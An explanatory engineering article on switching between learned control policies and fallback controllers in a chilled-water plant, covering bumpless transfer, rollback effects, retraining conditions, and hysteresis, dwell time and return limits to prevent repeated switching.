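Bumpless transfer means switching controllers without a sudden change in the command sent to the equipment. The incoming controller has to start from the current setpoints, and any internal memory it has must match them.

In a PID controller, the memory that matters most is the integral term, which accumulates past errors. Suppose a cooling valve is 60% open when a PID controller takes over. Its proportional term contributes 5%, but its integral term still holds 35% from the last time it ran. It would immediately move the valve to 40%. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a teaching notebook, prevents this by setting

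$$I = u_{\text{now}} - u_0 - P - D$$

where $u_{\text{now}}$ is the command that the equipment is receiving, $u_0$ a fixed offset, and $P$ and $D$ the proportional and derivative terms. With no offset or derivative term, the integral becomes 55% and the valve stays at 60%. The controller keeps making this correction while something else is in charge, so it is always ready to take over. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial PID instruction with the same feature built in.

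Even if the output is continuous at the moment of switching, a controller with mismatched memory can make a fast move just afterwards. Cheong and Safonov address this by resetting the slow and fast parts of the controller's memory separately. Controllers that calculate a change in output instead of the whole output are easier to swap. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates smooth switching between two of these, both in steady operation and while the process is still responding to a change. A neural policy may have no integrator, but if its inputs include the last four setpoints, engineers must fill them with the setpoints the plant actually received.

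Plant engineers often define bumpless transfer more narrowly. In a question published by the automation blog ISA Interchange, one engineer explains that the setpoint usually starts at the current measurement when control returns to automatic. After a bad update, that would leave the example plant at 8.0 °C, so a rollback needs a smooth start followed by a planned move to the safe setpoint.

The example plant's existing controller has no integrator, but a careless return from 8.0 to 6.0 °C would still suddenly increase the load on the chillers. Assume that the pipes hold 50 cubic metres of water, the plant normally delivers 2,500 kW of cooling, the hottest room is at 24.3 °C, and each move cools the water within 15 minutes. Cooling the water by 2 °C then takes about 116 kWh of cooling.

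| Return to 6.0 °C | Extra cooling load | Time until the room is back within its limit |
|---|---|---|
| One move of 2.0 °C | 465 kW for 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Two moves of 1.0 °C | 233 kW for 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Eight moves of 0.25 °C | 58 kW for two hours | 90 minutes |

If the running chillers have 300 kW to spare, only the single move would start another chiller. Eight small moves are best when the problem is energy use and every room is comfortable. An actual or forecast breach of the room limit justifies a faster return. Here two moves are as quick as one for the room, because the first move of 1.0 °C is enough to bring it down to 23.8 °C. If the room were at 24.8 °C, only the single move would bring it within the limit after an hour.

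### Failover at Google and in BCOOLER

Operators at Google's data centres could hand control back to local rules. According to Gamble and Gao, the system also continuously checked whether the AI was violating safety constraints and, if it was, switched smoothly and automatically to a "neutral state", with the local rules as backup. They do not define the neutral state or report how often the system used it. They also list constant communication between the cloud-based AI and the physical equipment as a safeguard. A plant with a remote controller should also fail over when it loses the connection.

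The building management system followed the old rules by default and ignored BCOOLER's recommendations until its operator turned on a switch to accept them. Luo and colleagues say that control returned to the rules automatically if a constraint was breached beyond the tolerance or if BCOOLER failed to produce any action. A software bug or a conflict between constraints could cause the second problem. If the limits on actions contradicted each other, going back to an older model would not have helped, because no version could have found a permitted action.

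### What rollback cannot undo

After engineers restore version 11, the building still holds heat from version 13's operation. That heat raises version 11's power use for several hours, so if they judge the rollback by its first afternoon, they could wrongly conclude that it failed.

A chemical unit may already have made off-specification product by the time operators roll back an update. If a reactor makes 10 tonnes an hour and the laboratory tests the product's purity every four hours, the plant may make 40 tonnes before anyone detects the problem. Rolling back stops the unit from making more, but someone still has to blend, reprocess or discard what it has already made.

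Equipment wear is permanent as well. If an oscillating policy starts a compressor 20 extra times, restoring the old weights does not undo the wear from those starts. At a waterworks, weeks of overdosing could degrade a filter so that it performs poorly under any policy.

The failed version's data also remain in the log, and some of them are still useful. The critic needs accurate records of poor results, such as one showing that 8.0 °C made a room too warm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of learning from unsafe proposals on a simulated pendulum. When training used only the safe actions that replaced those proposals, the finished policies proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs. When training kept the unsafe proposals as examples with a large penalty, the policies proposed none. Engineers should therefore remove false readings but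 keep accurate records of poor results.

### Restarting learning

Returning a learned policy to control and allowing it to learn again should be separate decisions. Version 11 can run with its weights frozen until engineers find the cause of version 13's fault, such as a stuck thermometer.

| Condition for resuming | In the example plant |
|---|---|
| Cause found | the hottest room's thermometer stuck at 23.0 °C for three days while the setpoint varied |
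| Faulty data marked | room temperatures from 288 decisions are invalid, but the power readings are usable |
| Test added | the critic must predict at least 0.3 °C of warming when the setpoint rises by 1 °C |
| Reduced authority | for two weeks, setpoints stay within 0.25 °C of version 11's, with no exploration |

Engineers should confirm that version 13 fails the new test and that version 11, a sound version, passes it. They should retrain from version 11, because version 13's weights still encode the false relationship that warm water does not warm the room. The retrained version has to go through the normal approval process. If nobody finds the cause of the fault, engineers should keep version 11 frozen, since more training could repeat the fault.

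With the reduced authority in the table, the hottest room loses at most about 0.13 °C of margin. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) automates a gradual handover from a working baseline to a learning policy as the critic improves. The method does not guarantee that constraints hold, so it could complement a fixed band but not replace it.

A policy can also retrain while the fallback controls the plant. In a design by Phan and colleagues, the learned controller keeps proposing actions in shadow mode, a simulator predicts the result of each one, and training uses those predictions. They tested this on a simulated rover that had to avoid obstacles. After about 71,000 updates, the rover's controller would have triggered the fallback in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100. But improvement was not steady, and after the first 20,000 updates the controller's average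 return was slightly worse than before retraining.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors training on the fallback's real actions, which needs no simulator. Neither approach suits the example plant well, because its fallback never varies the setpoint and a simulation of one 15-minute step ends before any warming appears. Running version 11 and varying its setpoint slightly once the two-week restriction ends would provide more useful training data. Both papers support keeping the original replay buffer during retraining, so that new samples replace old ones gradually and the policy changes more steadily.

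### Preventing repeated switching

If the learned policy resumes control as soon as the danger passes, it may recreate the danger. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the existing controller would keep the hottest room at 23.0 °C with a setpoint of 6.0 °C. Version 13 has regained control and is raising the setpoint toward 8.0 °C, by 0.25 °C at each decision. When the setpoint reaches 7.75 °C, the room's forecast temperature is almost 23.9 °C, above the 23.75 °C trigger, so the existing controller takes over and returns the setpoint to 6.0 °C. The forecast falls back to 23.0 °C, version 13 resumes, and the cycle repeats every two hours.

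*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which tested learned controllers on a laboratory cart and pendulum, warns that poorly designed switching can wear out actuators and destabilise the system. Hysteresis prevents this by making the condition for returning stricter than the condition for leaving. In the example plant, moving from 6.0 to 8.0 °C warms the room by 1.0 °C, so the room must be below 22.75 °C before version 13 can return without triggering another exit. Requiring 22.5 °C leaves a 0.25 °C margin for changes in weather. Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the returning controller for several steps and restoring it only if the simulation predicts no new exit.

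A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a set period after each switch. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, simulated a small system whose learned controller was unstable. Without a fallback, the system's state grew exponentially. With a dwell time of one step, it oscillated around the switching threshold. With 30 steps, the fallback took over once and the system settled. They also prove that the long-run cost stays bounded even if the learned controller is unstable. The proof applies only to linear plants with a fallback known to be stable.

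Waiting for the state to cross a threshold is risky when dead time is long. *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) instead proposes switching to the fallback when the two controllers' actions differ too much, then keeping it in control for a fixed number of steps. If the largest allowed difference were 1.5 °C, the example plant would immediately reject a request for 8.0 °C, because the existing controller requests 6.0 °C. This limit would also block a correct request for 8.0 °C, so engineers have to raise it as they gain confidence in warmer settings.

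The dwell time should apply only to the fallback, because the learned controller must be free to hand over at any moment. A one-day dwell is long enough for most of the stored heat to leave the example plant, and it costs about $24 if the alarm was false. After a rollback for high energy use, a week or more is better, because power varies a lot from day to day.

A limit on the number of returns to the learned policy stops repeated switching from a persistent fault, which hysteresis and dwell time only slow down. In the original Simplex design, on which Phan and colleagues built theirs, a controller that proposed an unsafe action stayed disabled until someone manually re-enabled it. The example plant could allow one automatic return a week and require an engineer's approval after a second exit. The robot system in *ELEVATE* (2026) records every rejected request to change controllers. The engineer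 could use a similar log to see how often returns to the learned policy were rejected and which condition blocked each one.
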